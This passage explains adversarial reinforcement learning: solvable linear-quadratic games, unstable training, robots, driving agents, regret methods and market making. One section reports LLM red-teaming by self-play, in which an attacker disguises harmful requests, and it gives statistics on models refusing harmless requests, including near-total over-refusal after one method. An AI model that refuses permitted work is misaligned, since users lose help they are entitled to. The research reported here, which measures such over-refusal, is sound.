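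### A game small enough to solve by hand

Neural networks make it hard to see why an agent trained against an adversary behaves as it does. A much simpler game has an exact answer. Let x be an error, such as a boat's distance from its course, and let the error at the next step be

x′ = x + u + w,

where u is the agent's correction and w is the adversary's push. At every step, the agent incurs a cost of x² + u² − γ²w². It minimises the total, and the adversary maximises it. The last term charges the adversary for pushing, so a smaller γ² means a stronger adversary. (This γ is not the discount factor, and the game has no discounting.) Control engineers call such problems linear-quadratic, because the error changes linearly and the costs are squares.

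*Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the general solution. We can derive the solution for this game by first supposing that an error of x leads to a total cost of Px² from then on.

1. The correction leaves an error of y = x + u. The adversary picks w to maximise P(y + w)² − γ²w². Its best push is w = Py/(γ² − P), which makes the cost My², with M = γ²P/(γ² − P). This works only if P is less than γ². Otherwise, the adversary gains by pushing without limit.
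2. The agent picks u to minimise u² + M(x + u)². The answer is u = −kx with k = M/(1 + M), and the resulting cost is kx².
3. Adding this step's x² gives P = 1 + k. Substituting this into the formulas for M and k gives k(1 + k) = γ²/(γ² − 1).

The gain k is the fraction of the error that the agent corrects in one step. The table shows how k changes with the adversary's strength. "Ordinary noise" means independent random pushes that average zero. The last column gives the cost per step under a constant push of size 1, which is 1 + 1/k².

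| γ² | Gain k | Added cost under ordinary noise | Cost of a steady push |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.618 | 0% | 3.62 |
| 10 | 0.667 | 0.4% | 3.25 |
| 5 | 0.725 | 2% | 2.90 |
| Falling to 2 | Rising to 1 | Rising to 24% | Falling to 2.00 |

The robust agent corrects errors more strongly. At γ² = 5 it does 2 per cent worse under ordinary noise and 20 per cent better under a steady push, the kind of disturbance a modelling error tends to produce. Close to γ² = 2 it removes nearly the whole error at once, and does 24 per cent worse under noise and 45 per cent better under the steady push. A little robustness therefore sacrifices little performance under noise here, but the loss grows quickly as the adversary gets stronger. Lee, Zhang and colleagues prove bounds on this loss for linear systems in general. It tends to be small where the controls can easily move the system in every direction,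 and large where disturbances can.

On the ledge, preparing for the worst made the robot avoid the more rewarding route. Here it makes the agent more active, because the adversary can push in every state. At γ² = 5 the adversary's best push is 0.145x, which drives the error further out, just as the adversary on InvertedPendulum pushed a leaning pole further over. The best push is zero only when the error is zero. The adversary therefore has the least leverage in the state that the task rewards, so the same behaviour both reduces its leverage and does the task well.

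### When taking turns fails

The formula gives the equilibrium, but two learners that take turns may never reach it. When γ² is 3, the equilibrium gain is 0.823. Suppose the agent starts with the ordinary gain of 0.618, which already removes most of any error, and is held fixed while the adversary learns. A steady push of size w then adds 3.62w² per step to the agent's penalty but only 3w² to the adversary's. The adversary always benefits from pushing harder, so it keeps increasing its pushes until the error no longer shrinks. If the agent's gain had been above 0.707, the adversary would not have benefited from such pushes and would have settled on a finite one.

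Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the system can become unstable in linear-quadratic games when the agent and adversary take turns training, as in RARL. In one of their examples, an error grows 2.7-fold at each time step without control, while the agent's initial policy shrinks it to 63 per cent of its size. Even so, the system became unstable when the adversary trained against this fixed policy in tiny updates.

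A second example began with an agent that could withstand the worst adversary. The adversary made 100 updates and settled on a push of 2.56 times the error. The agent then trained against this fixed adversary, and its own updates destabilised the system. At each step, the adversary incurred a penalty of 13.6 times the squared error, which the agent received as a reward because the game was zero-sum. Once the agent had reduced its own correction far enough, this reward exceeded all its penalties, so it gained by letting the error grow instead of controlling it.

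RARL with capped forces has no such payment, so the second example doesn't apply directly. The first kind of failure is more general. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* that when a system is hard to stabilise, learning to upset it is easier than learning to control it. The adversary then improves faster than the agent, which mostly experiences failures, and the final policy may even be less robust than before.

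Zhang, Hu and Başar prove that a different schedule works for linear-quadratic games. The agent starts from a policy that already withstands the worst adversary, and the adversary trains fully after each of the agent's updates. The agent's policy then withstands the worst adversary throughout training and converges to the equilibrium. To find a starting policy, they adjusted the agent's policy to reduce the largest factor by which it could amplify a disturbance. After this adjustment, their first example converged even when both players updated at the same time.

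The proof doesn't cover neural networks. When Tessler and colleagues trained their adversary more relative to the agent, performance fell, but the agent also received fewer updates. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) still lists instability and poor convergence among the method's main problems. *UACER* (2025) surveys attempted remedies, such as limiting the adversary or strengthening it gradually.

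### Robots with legs

An early test on hardware used a pendulum with two motors on one axle. Gu, Jia and Choset (2019), in *Adversary A3C for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, gave one motor to the agent and the other to the adversary. The agent's motor was too weak to lift the half-metre rod directly, so the agent had to swing it at least three times to get it upright. The researchers tuned the adversary's strength by hand so that the agent could still succeed. They trained in simulation first, then briefly on the real machine. The agent did better than one trained without an adversary, both with and without disturbances.

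The closest recent counterpart for walking robots is Zhang, Cao and colleagues' *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (2025). They trained a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, against an adversary that could distort the robot's sensor readings and its map of the ground, alter its commands, and change the strength of its motors. The adversary didn't push the robot's body. It earned reward when the robot tilted, wobbled or fell, and lost some for every step on which it attacked.

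Because of the penalty for attacking, the adversary learned to leave the robot alone on flat ground and strike as it began to climb stairs. A second adversary, trained without the penalty, attacked constantly, and the robot's policy became conservative. In simulation without disturbances, that policy lost more performance than one trained with domain randomization. Zhang, Cao and colleagues explain that a constant attack is easy to detect, so the robot learns to act defensively instead of fixing its weaknesses. They don't describe what this defensive walking looks like.

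A test on real terrain, with 20 attempts per surface, compared the policy trained against the selective adversary with the one trained using domain randomization.

| Surface | Domain randomization | Selective adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

The adversarially trained robot tripped and slipped less on the stairs and slopes. It also finished a 48-second dance, while the other robot lost its balance after 26 seconds. In simulation with no disturbances, it followed its commanded speed slightly more closely than the other policy, with an average error of 0.195 metres per second against 0.206, so it did not gain stability by slowing down. The reward discouraged slowing down because it depended on moving at the commanded speed, and standing still when told to walk would have lost the robot reward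 at every step.

According to Zhang, Cao and colleagues, Long and colleagues trained a quadruped's walking policy in a zero-sum game against an adversary that learned to apply external disturbances, and the robot became better at resisting them. In *HAFO* (2025), a humanoid learned to control its legs despite adversarial movements of its own upper body and random pushes. Neither account gives measurements of how the robot's gait or speed changed.

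Most descriptions of posture are of robots that trained without a learned adversary. The humanoid in *ADAPT* (2026) trained with pulls of up to 40 newtons on its torso and was tested in simulation with pulls of up to 60. It adjusted its whole body to resist the pull and followed its speed command better than a baseline policy did. When an operator pushed the real robot as it stood still, it also changed its posture and held its position more firmly. This resembles the small linear-quadratic game, in which a robust agent corrects more strongly.

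The four-legged robot in *SAC-Loco* (2025) turns its head or tail towards a push because its body withstands more force lengthwise than sideways. The engineers calculated the best angle and trained the robot to turn to it, so the robot did not discover this strategy itself.

A robot trained to resist every push will also resist helpful ones. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance* (2025) notes that policies trained to resist outside forces often react unnaturally and make it hard for a person to guide the robot by hand.

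### What has replaced the 2017 results

RARL's training scheme remains in use. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) applies the same alternating updates to small aircraft, with a newer learning algorithm in place of TRPO. For legged robots, though, researchers usually transfer policies from simulation to reality without an adversary. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026) attributes this transfer to domain randomization and careful measurement of the real motors.

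Some engineers now try to measure the disturbance while the robot is moving. *PACE* (2026) points out that a single policy trained on many random conditions has to hedge against all of them at once. The paper's method instead estimates the current disturbance at each joint, cancels it directly, and also passes the estimate to the policy, which then has less need to hedge against every possible disturbance.

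In *RobustRLlib*, the broadest recent comparison, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) put 17 robust learning methods, including RARL, into one software library and tested them under 273 kinds and strengths of disturbance. Robust methods beat standard ones on average, which agrees with the 2017 result, but both groups got much worse as the disturbances grew. The type of disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it would do well. RARL's success with altered mass and friction in 2017 is therefore weak evidence that it will cope with the same changes on another robot or task.

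## Overcaution and its price

The robot that plans for a fall probability of 0.2 takes the safe path and earns 10 instead of the 16.95 it could earn on the ledge at the nominal odds. We know every number in that example, so we can be sure the loss comes from caution. A neural network that earns less after adversarial training may also be too cautious, or it may have learned the task badly.

### Measuring the cost

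The usual measure is return without the adversary. Researchers train one agent in the ordinary way and another against an adversary, then test both undisturbed. The amount by which the second agent falls short is the price of its robustness. Its benefit is how much more it earns than the ordinary agent when the disturbance is present. If the disturbance occurs in a share q of all runs, robust training pays off on average when

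q > price / (price + benefit).

In the ledge example, choosing the path loses 6.95 if the odds are good and gains 10 − 7.14 = 2.86 if they are bad (p = 0.2). The path is therefore the better bet only for someone who thinks the bad odds are more than 71 per cent likely.

A low return alone doesn't show that an agent is cautious, since a walker that falls over halfway may earn no more than one that creeps along. Distance covered and speed measure behaviour more directly, but slowing down for a real hazard is reasonable, so a test for overcaution has to measure speed where there is no hazard. The equivalent measure for language models is how often they refuse harmless requests.

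### Crashes and progress on a racetrack

In *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to drive on a speedway in the racing simulator TORCS. The agent saw images of the road and chose among nine combinations of steering and acceleration. After every ten steps, an adversary took over the agent's car for one step, choosing from the same nine actions. A single bad action rarely causes a crash, but an adversary that steers the same way each time can gradually force the car into the wall.

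The agent earned reward for moving fast along the road and close to its centre. It lost 2.5 whenever the car was stuck or damaged, far more than it could earn in one step. To make the agent averse to risk, Pan and colleagues gave it ten estimates of each action's value and subtracted 0.1 times their variance from their average. For example, an action with an average of 5 and no variance scores 5, while one with an average of 5.5 and a variance of 9 scores 4.6, so the agent picks the first. The adversary added the same term instead of subtracting it, so it sought situations in which the estimates disagreed.

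The table gives the average crash penalty per episode, using the best result for each agent. The last five agents used multiple value estimates.

| Training | Undisturbed | Random actions | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, single estimate | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Ordinary, multiple estimates | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Random actions | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
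| Random actions, risk-averse | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Adversary, risk-averse | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

With no disturbance, the ordinary agent incurred about one penalty every three episodes, and the risk-averse agent trained against the adversary incurred about one every thirty. Training with random actions reduced penalties almost as much, so the learned adversary added little to safety in undisturbed driving. Training against it did help when another trained adversary attacked, where the penalty was 0.1 instead of 2.0.

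We can't tell from Pan and colleagues' crash table whether the safest agent drove more skilfully or more slowly. For that, we would need to compare the crash figures with the distance each car covered. They measured progress in two ways, one of which ignored the car's position across the road, but published the results only as curves. The reward discouraged stopping completely, since a stationary car makes no progress, but an agent could still drive more slowly to reduce crashes.

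### Driving among hostile cars

More recent studies put the adversary in the surrounding traffic. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) shows cars that turn left across the agent's path, brake suddenly or cut in. The agent trained without the adversary hits them, while the adversarially trained one yields at the junction or slows down in time. Yielding is right when the other car turns, but the agent would be overcautious if it also waited for cars that were going to let it pass.

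An adversary can also lower the agent's return without causing a crash. In another example from the same work, a hostile car forces the agent away from the centre of its lane, and the agent stops making progress. Training on such encounters gives the agent a reason to avoid delays as well as collisions, which should discourage needless waiting.

*Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a robust policy over 100 runs on a three-lane highway full of adversarial cars. The policy earned more reward and kept going for longer, but its driving style depended heavily on how the reward was weighted. With a large reward for speed, it accelerated constantly and soon crashed. With a smaller one, the cars learned to change lanes to survive, but they also switched back and forth between empty lanes until the researchers added a reward for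 keeping right. We therefore can't attribute a slow driver's behaviour to the adversary without comparing it with an otherwise identical driver trained in ordinary traffic.

*Zero-shot Transfer Learning of Driving Policy via Socially Adversarial Traffic Flow* (2023) kept part of each adversarial car's policy fixed to keep the attacks moderate. It compared drivers in several kinds of traffic on success rate and speed. Both measures are necessary because a driver that waits for a huge gap at every junction will have a high success rate but travel slowly.

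Published counts of needless braking are hard to find. Counting needless stops requires a standard for when braking is necessary. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) evaluates generated traffic scenarios with a rule-based expert that has exact information about every vehicle and makes an emergency stop when it predicts a frontal or side collision. Researchers could also use this expert as the standard, by running it alongside a trained driver and counting the driver's stops that the expert would not have made.

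### When the uncertainty set is too wide

An agent can become overcautious because its uncertainty set includes conditions it will never meet. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (Dong, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a helicopter controller whose adversary can set physical parameters to impossible values. The controller then has to sacrifice performance in real conditions to handle those values better.

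Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, found a similar effect on a real robot, a four-wheeled carrier that follows a person from about a metre away. One neural network recognised the hand gestures that told the robot to start or stop following. Another used 541 laser distance readings to choose one of seven commands, such as "forward" or "stay". Both networks learned from labelled examples instead of trial and error, so this isn't reinforcement learning, but their training objective also included a worst case.

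The researchers wanted the following network never to drive forward into an obstacle. At level 1, the rule applied when three neighbouring laser beams measured less than 20 centimetres. At level 2, one beam was enough. Level 3 also covered a wider range of readings from the other beams. Each level covered every situation in the level before.

| Safety rule | Accuracy on held-out examples | Test scenarios completed |
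|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The level 1 and level 2 robots failed only while driving forward, close to the boundary of the forbidden situations. Both failed to get around some boxes and through a narrow hallway. But the rule did remove a weakness. An attacker could alter the readings to make the network trained without the rule drive forward when a large object was 10 centimetres ahead.

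Lechner and colleagues distinguish three types of error. A transient error is a wrong output for one input when all similar inputs get correct outputs. A systematic error affects every input. A conditional error is confined to one region of inputs. They prove that training with a worst-case rule tends to produce conditional errors outside the region the rule covers. The following robot fits this pattern, since the stricter networks failed in every scenario where the level 1 network failed.

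The gesture network made transient errors instead. After training against changes of up to 2 steps per pixel on a 256-step scale, it misread gestures and switched the robot on or off by mistake 18 times over seven scenarios, compared with twice after ordinary training. Only the conditional errors resemble a robot that is too reluctant to move, so judging by the fall in accuracy would overstate how timid training has made the robot.

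In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested whether five newer techniques, including larger networks, had solved the problem. They trained 456 models for three tasks. In simulated driving from camera images, no network trained against the strongest attacks could drive safely, while most ordinary networks completed all 200 runs in the seasons they had trained on. The researchers concluded that the loss of accuracy still outweighed the gains from the new techniques by a factor of about ten.

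One of their gesture experiments had a more encouraging result. The largest image network classified 88.9 per cent of new images correctly after training against strong attacks with extra noise in its weights, compared with 85.9 per cent after ordinary training. Its accuracy under attack rose from 20.8 to 89.7 per cent. A smaller network with ordinary training was still the most accurate on new images, at 94.1 per cent, but larger networks seem to lose less accuracy when trained for robustness.

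### Averaging over the worst few

Dong and colleagues tried to make an agent less sensitive to unlikely extremes by training a group of adversaries. Their method, ROLAH, maximises the agent's average return against the k most harmful adversaries.

Suppose three adversaries set the fall probability on the ledge to 0.2, 0.05 and 0.02. The ledge is then worth 7.14, 13.79 and 16.95, respectively. A worst-case planner uses only the 7.14, so it takes the path, which is worth 10. A planner that averages the two worst values gets 10.47 for the ledge and takes it, because the most extreme adversary no longer determines the choice alone.

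In ROLAH, however, the adversaries keep learning. If they all found the most harmful option, each would choose 0.2, and the average would be 7.14 again. The new objective would then equal the old worst case, so it can make the agent less pessimistic only as long as training leaves the adversaries different from one another.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on three simulated bodies with 10 random seeds. They compared it with ordinary training, RARL, and an earlier method that averages over a population of adversaries. Each cell gives the normalised return without a disturbance, then the return against a new adversary trained to exploit that agent.

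| Task | Ordinary | RARL | Average over all | ROLAH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.78 / 0.42 | 0.79 / 0.54 | 0.84 / 0.70 | 0.95 / 0.84 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.77 / 0.16 | 0.72 / 0.19 | 0.76 / 0.24 | 0.87 / 0.52 |
| Walker2d | 0.85 / 0.36 | 0.84 / 0.34 | 0.43 / 0.34 | 0.84 / 0.68 |

ROLAH did best under attack on every task. With no disturbance, it also beat ordinary training on Hopper and HalfCheetah. Reduced pessimism can't explain this, because an ordinary agent has no adversary to be pessimistic about. Averaging over all the adversaries should be the least pessimistic adversarial method, yet on Walker2d it earned only half as much reward as ordinary training. These results are good evidence that ROLAH trains agents well, but weak evidence that it does so by reducing overcaution.

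### Minimising regret

Another response is to replace the worst-case return with regret, which usually means the gap between the return an agent gets and the best return possible in the same environment. If the robot takes the path and p is 0.02, its regret is 6.95. If it takes the ledge and p is 0.2, its regret is 2.86. A robot that minimises its largest possible regret therefore takes the ledge, because regret includes the reward missed by being too careful.

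*Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024) defines regret differently, as the gap between what a policy would earn without the adversary and what the same policy would earn with it. The adversary changes only what the agent observes, for example by shifting the apparent position of a nearby car. The path has no regret, because its value is always 10, while the ledge has a regret of 9.81. A robot minimising this regret would take the path even if the adversary could raise p only to 0.1, where the ledge is still worth more than the path. Minimising this kind of regret can therefore make an agent more cautious than worst-case planning does.

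Belaire and colleagues acknowledge that regret can be conservative, and they correct for it in one of their methods. They subtract β times the regret from the policy's ordinary value, where β is a number that the designer chooses. If V is the value without the adversary and W the value with it, then

V − β(V − W) = (1 − β)V + βW.

So β works like the probability that an adversary is present. In the ledge example, the robot switches to the path when β exceeds 0.71, the same break-even share as before. The correction makes the agent less cautious by reintroducing a probability, which worst-case methods were designed to avoid.

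Exact regret is hard to compute, so Belaire and colleagues approximate it. At each step, the agent compares the reward for its action in the state it observes with the lowest reward for the same action in any state the adversary could have disguised as that one. It learns to keep the sum of these gaps small. The researchers suggest that a car trained this way might leave other vehicles enough room to allow for errors in its distance readings.

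In the highway task, the car must stay in the fast lane as long as possible without colliding. The table shows average scores over 50 seeds. The attack comes from an adversary trained against each agent. DQN and PPO are standard learning algorithms, and each robust method is compared with whichever of the two belongs to the same family. The last column is calculated from the two scores.

| Method | Undisturbed | Attacked | Break-even share of attacked drives |
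|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 24.91 | 3.68 | – |
| CARRL (worst case) | 24.40 | 4.86 | 30% |
| WocaR (worst case) | 21.49 | 6.15 | 58% |
| Regret-based DQN | 24.85 | 22.65 | 0.3% |
| Ordinary PPO | 22.80 | 13.63 | – |
| Regret-based PPO | 21.01 | 20.59 | 20% |

WocaR loses 3.42 points on an undisturbed road and gains only 2.47 under attack, so it helps overall only if an adversary interferes with most drives. The regret-based DQN loses almost nothing when undisturbed. The regret-based PPO loses 8 per cent, which is reasonable only where attacks are common. The ordinary DQN's undisturbed scores varied a great deal, so the figures for the DQN family are rough.

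Regret training can teach a car to stay in situations where a wrong action does little damage, without necessarily making it harder to fool. In a separate example with well-timed attacks, a third regret-based method changed its action in response to 60 per cent of the attacks but still scored 20.1, close to the undisturbed score of about 22. WocaR changed its action in response to only 12 per cent of the attacks, but scored 6.63.

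### When disturbances can reverse at every step

Even an uncertainty set of the right size can make an agent too cautious if the adversary can move within it too freely. *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes an adversary that makes the wind blow hard to the southeast at one step and to the northwest at the next, which real wind doesn't do. Rectangular uncertainty sets give the adversary the same kind of unrealistic freedom.

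Liang and colleagues limit how much the disturbance can change from one step to the next. As usual, each disturbance may be no larger than ε, but it also may not differ from the previous one by more than a second limit, which they usually set to ε/5. An adversary pushing at full strength in one direction then needs ten steps to reach full strength in the opposite direction. If the second limit is more than 2ε, it has no effect.

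The training method, GRAD, keeps a collection of past agents and past adversaries. It trains a new agent against a mixture of the adversaries and a new adversary against a mixture of the agents, adds both to the collection, and recalculates the mixtures so that neither side could do better by changing its own mixture. Training continues until the two sides are close to an equilibrium.

In theory, linking disturbances can only weaken a perfect adversary, because it removes options. In the experiments, though, learned adversaries often did more damage when their disturbances were linked. Liang and colleagues explain that a steady push in one direction is harder to withstand than alternating pushes, and that an adversary with fewer options finds a good attack more easily. Agents trained with WocaR kept their balance under the usual attacks but tended to fall to one side under linked ones. An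 agent can therefore be prepared for sudden changes that never happen and still be vulnerable to a steady disturbance such as wind.

Across five simulated bodies, GRAD received 45 per cent more reward on average than the strongest competitor when linked attacks distorted the agent's observations. On the humanoid, when the adversary altered the agent's actions, it received 40 per cent more under linked attacks and 17 per cent more under unlinked ones. Without an attack, its returns were similar to those of other robust agents. Linking the disturbances thus gave much more protection for about the same loss of reward in calm conditions, but we can't conclude that it made the agents less cautious in those conditions.

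### When the adversary learns too fast

An agent can also perform badly without disturbances because its adversary learned faster than it did. Pan and colleagues found that their driving agent earned no reward if the adversary acted from the start, so they trained the agent alone for 550,000 steps before introducing the adversary. Lee and Lee instead change the adversary's reward for strong disturbances.

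In RARL, the adversary benefits from any push that raises the agent's cost. Cost-to-disturbance ratio adversarial training (CoDRA) keeps the agent's goal the same, but the adversary maximises the agent's total cost divided by the total squared size of its own pushes. Doubling every push makes the divisor four times as large, so the adversary benefits only if the cost more than quadruples. Suppose the pushes have a total squared size of 1 and lead to a cost of 5, a ratio of 5. If doubling them raises the cost to 15, the ratio falls to 3.75 and the adversary does better with the gentler pushes. If doubling them knocks the pendulum over and raises the cost to 40, the ratio rises to 10.

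The method worked very well on the double pendulum. The table gives the average cost under a steady sideways push. Lower is better.

| Push | CoDRA | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.91 (random pushes) |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random pushes) |
| 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (RARL) |
| 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (RARL) |

At a push of 4, the pendulum fell in 8 per cent of runs with CoDRA, compared with 54 to 100 per cent with ordinary training, random masses and the three earlier adversarial methods. CoDRA's advantage nearly disappeared at a push of 6, which was more than the adversary could apply during training. CoDRA also did poorly with a heavy upper link and a light lower one, where its cost was 6.17, compared with 1.65 for the takeover method.

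CoDRA helped little on the single pendulum. Its undisturbed cost was 1.91, about three times that of ordinary training. Compared with ordinary training, its cost was 19 per cent higher under a steady push of 6 and 14 per cent lower with the worst combination of masses, where training on random masses did better still. Most of the differences from the best method were within the variation between seeds. Lee and Lee suggest that CoDRA helps most when an unrestrained adversary would ruin training, and a single pendulum recovers from most pushes.

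On the undisturbed double pendulum, even the best method before CoDRA had eleven times CoDRA's cost. The earlier agents had not learned to balance well. They were not overcautious, since holding a pendulum upright leaves little room for caution. A poor undisturbed score after training against a fast adversary therefore often means the agent lacks skill, and narrowing the uncertainty set in response may address the wrong problem.

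### Refusing harmless requests

A language model can always avoid giving a harmful answer by refusing to answer. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, measured how often models refuse after training against a learned attacker. In their method, Self-RedTeam, the same model rewrites a request as the attacker and then replies as the defender. A separate classifier judges the request and the reply.

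Half of the original requests are harmful, and the attacker tries to disguise them as innocent. The other half are harmless, and the attacker tries to make them look suspicious. The defender gains a reward h for a harmless reply and loses h for a harmful one. It also gains f for choosing correctly whether to refuse or answer, and loses f for choosing wrongly. A model that refuses everything would earn h + f on harmful requests and h − f on harmless ones, an average of h. A model that always chooses correctly and answers safely earns h + f. If all the requests were harmful, the two models would earn the same, and answering a request would never earn more than refusing it.

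The table shows results before and after training. The first two columns give the share of harmless requests that the model answered. The last column gives how often a judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4o's, with a correction for length.

| Model | Harmless but disguised | Harmless, plainly worded | Preferred answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.2% → 96.6% | 87.2% → 89.0% | 21.1% → 21.2% |
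| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.2% → 97.9% | 94.8% → 96.0% | 33.4% → 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.2% → 96.9% | 95.6% → 96.3% | 36.9% → 38.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4% → 93.6% | 92.4% → 94.9% | 24.7% → 21.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety training removed | 99.2% → 80.6% | 98.8% → 92.0% | 19.7% → 16.3% |

In the four standard models, training made refusals more common for harmless requests that looked like attacks and less common for plainly worded ones. The increase was much larger in the model that started without safety training, which went from refusing almost nothing to refusing about one in five of the harmless requests that looked like attacks.

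A model can also become less useful without refusing more. When Liu and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter model using only the game's rewards, its share of preferred answers fell from 36.9 to 21.0 per cent, though it still answered more than 95 per cent of harmless requests. Training on a fixed set of attacks also lowered the share, to 22.5 per cent, so the learned attacker did not cause the drop. Adding ordinary training on the original model's own answers raised the share to 38.1 per cent.

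Without private reasoning before each reply, the standard Llama model answered only 52.8 per cent of the disguised harmless requests. After training with LLM-LAT, an adversarial method that doesn't use a learned attacker of this kind, the same model answered 0.4 per cent of plainly worded harmless requests, down from 92.4 per cent. Adversarial training can therefore produce extreme overcaution when it doesn't sufficiently penalise refusal.

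Unlike in a game with disturbed dynamics, the attacker here chooses the request, and the exchange ends after one reply, so the model can't steer towards safer situations. Refusing is always possible and never harmful, whereas a robot on a staircase may have no safe action. Liu and colleagues also count needless refusals as a win for the attacker, which is like rewarding RARL's adversary for making a robot walk slowly on a dry floor. Their results are therefore a guide to what happens when designers explicitly penalise overcaution, but we can infer little from them about robots trained without that penalty.

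### Robust agents that also do better undisturbed

If caution always had a price, adversarially trained agents would never do better without a disturbance. They sometimes do, as RARL's undisturbed returns and ROLAH's results on Hopper showed. Belaire and colleagues report more cases in simulated bodies:

| Task, undisturbed | Ordinary PPO | WocaR | Regret-based PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2741 | 3136 | 3473 |
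| Walker2d | 3635 | 4594 | 4743 |
| HalfCheetah | 5566 | 3993 | 4426 |

The robust agents were 14 to 30 per cent better on Hopper and Walker2d, and 20 to 28 per cent worse on HalfCheetah, possibly because Hopper and Walker2d can fall, so learning to keep their balance helps even when undisturbed, while HalfCheetah mainly needs to run fast. But another agent trained against a learned adversary scored 6289 on HalfCheetah when undisturbed, 13 per cent more than ordinary PPO.

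Adversarial training may affect an agent's undisturbed return in two ways. It may help the agent find a better policy, which raises the return, and it may make the agent too cautious, which lowers it. The measured difference in return combines both effects, so a difference of zero could mean that neither occurred or that they cancelled out. Researchers could separate them by removing the adversary and continuing to train. If the return then rose quickly, and the agent moved faster without falling more often, it had probably been too cautious.

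Performance lost to overcaution is easier to see in a task that ordinary training already solves perfectly, because better learning can't offset it. In the video game Pong, Belaire and colleagues' ordinary agent scored 21, the maximum, when undisturbed. Among the robust methods, CARRL scored 13, while WocaR and the regret-based agents also scored 21.

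## Retreat to states where the adversary can do little

One of the cars that Belaire and colleagues trained to minimize regret seemed to stay in situations where a wrong action does little damage. We have no formula for how much damage is possible in each situation when a neural network drives a car, but we do have one for automated market making. There we can calculate how much damage the adversary can do in each state and check whether trained agents move to the states where it can do the least.

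### Quotes, spread and inventory

A market maker is a trader who continuously offers to buy and sell the same asset. Suppose a share's price is £100, and the market maker offers to buy one share at £99.30 (the bid) and to sell one at £100.70 (the ask). These two prices are its quotes, and the £1.40 between them is the spread. If one customer sells to the market maker and another buys from it before the price moves, it earns £1.40.

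After a run of sellers, the market maker holds a stock of shares, called its inventory, and loses money if the price falls. After a run of buyers, its inventory is negative because it has sold shares it must buy back later, and it loses money if the price rises. A market maker with too many shares can lower both quotes so that fewer customers sell to it and more buy from it.

Market-making models usually include an explicit reason to avoid holding inventory. *Avellaneda-Stoikov and Cartea-Jaimungal as One Framework* (2026) describes one tradition that gives the market maker a risk-averse preference over its final wealth and another that subtracts a penalty proportional to the square of its inventory. *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Spooner and Savani, 2020) showed that an agent rewarded only for profit can learn to avoid inventory by training against an adversary.

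### The adversary's leverage in one step

Spooner and Savani's game lasts up to 200 steps. At each step, the agent sees the time and its inventory and sets its two quotes. The adversary sees the same information and sets one or more features of the market.

| Symbol | Feature | Adversary's range | Fixed market |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | Price drift: the average change in price over 200 steps | −5 to 5 | 0 |
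| A | Order arrival: how many orders reach the market | 105 to 175 | 140 |
| k | Order-book depth: how quickly trades become rarer as a quote moves away from the current price | 1.125 to 1.875 | 1.5 |

Let the bid be δ₊ below the current price and the ask δ₋ above it. On average, the agent then buys λ₊ = A e^(−kδ₊) shares and sells λ₋ = A e^(−kδ₋) shares per step. In the formulas below, A and the drift b are also amounts per step, so A is 0.7 in the fixed market and b is at most 0.025 in either direction.

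We measure the agent's wealth as its cash plus its inventory H at the current price. Buying a share at δ₊ below the price adds δ₊ immediately, and the share then gains b on average. Selling a share adds δ₋, but the agent misses the gain of b. The shares it already holds gain bH. The expected payoff for one step is therefore

f = λ₊(δ₊ + b) + λ₋(δ₋ − b) + bH.

Collecting the terms that contain b gives

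f = λ₊δ₊ + λ₋δ₋ + b(H + λ₊ − λ₋).

The first two terms are the agent's income from the spread, which the drift doesn't affect. The drift matters only through the last term, where b is multiplied by the agent's inventory plus its expected net purchases. The adversary pushes the price down if this sum is positive and up if it is negative. An agent that keeps the sum near zero makes the drift adversary harmless, even though the adversary still has all its options.

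Drift costs the agent little in a single step, but the losses add up. An agent that held ten shares for 200 steps could lose 0.025 × 10 × 200 = 50, most of the 67 an agent typically earns in the fixed market.

### Why retreat is cheap here

To find the best bid for a given drift, we maximise A e^(−kδ₊)(δ₊ + b). The derivative is

A e^(−kδ₊)[1 − k(δ₊ + b)],

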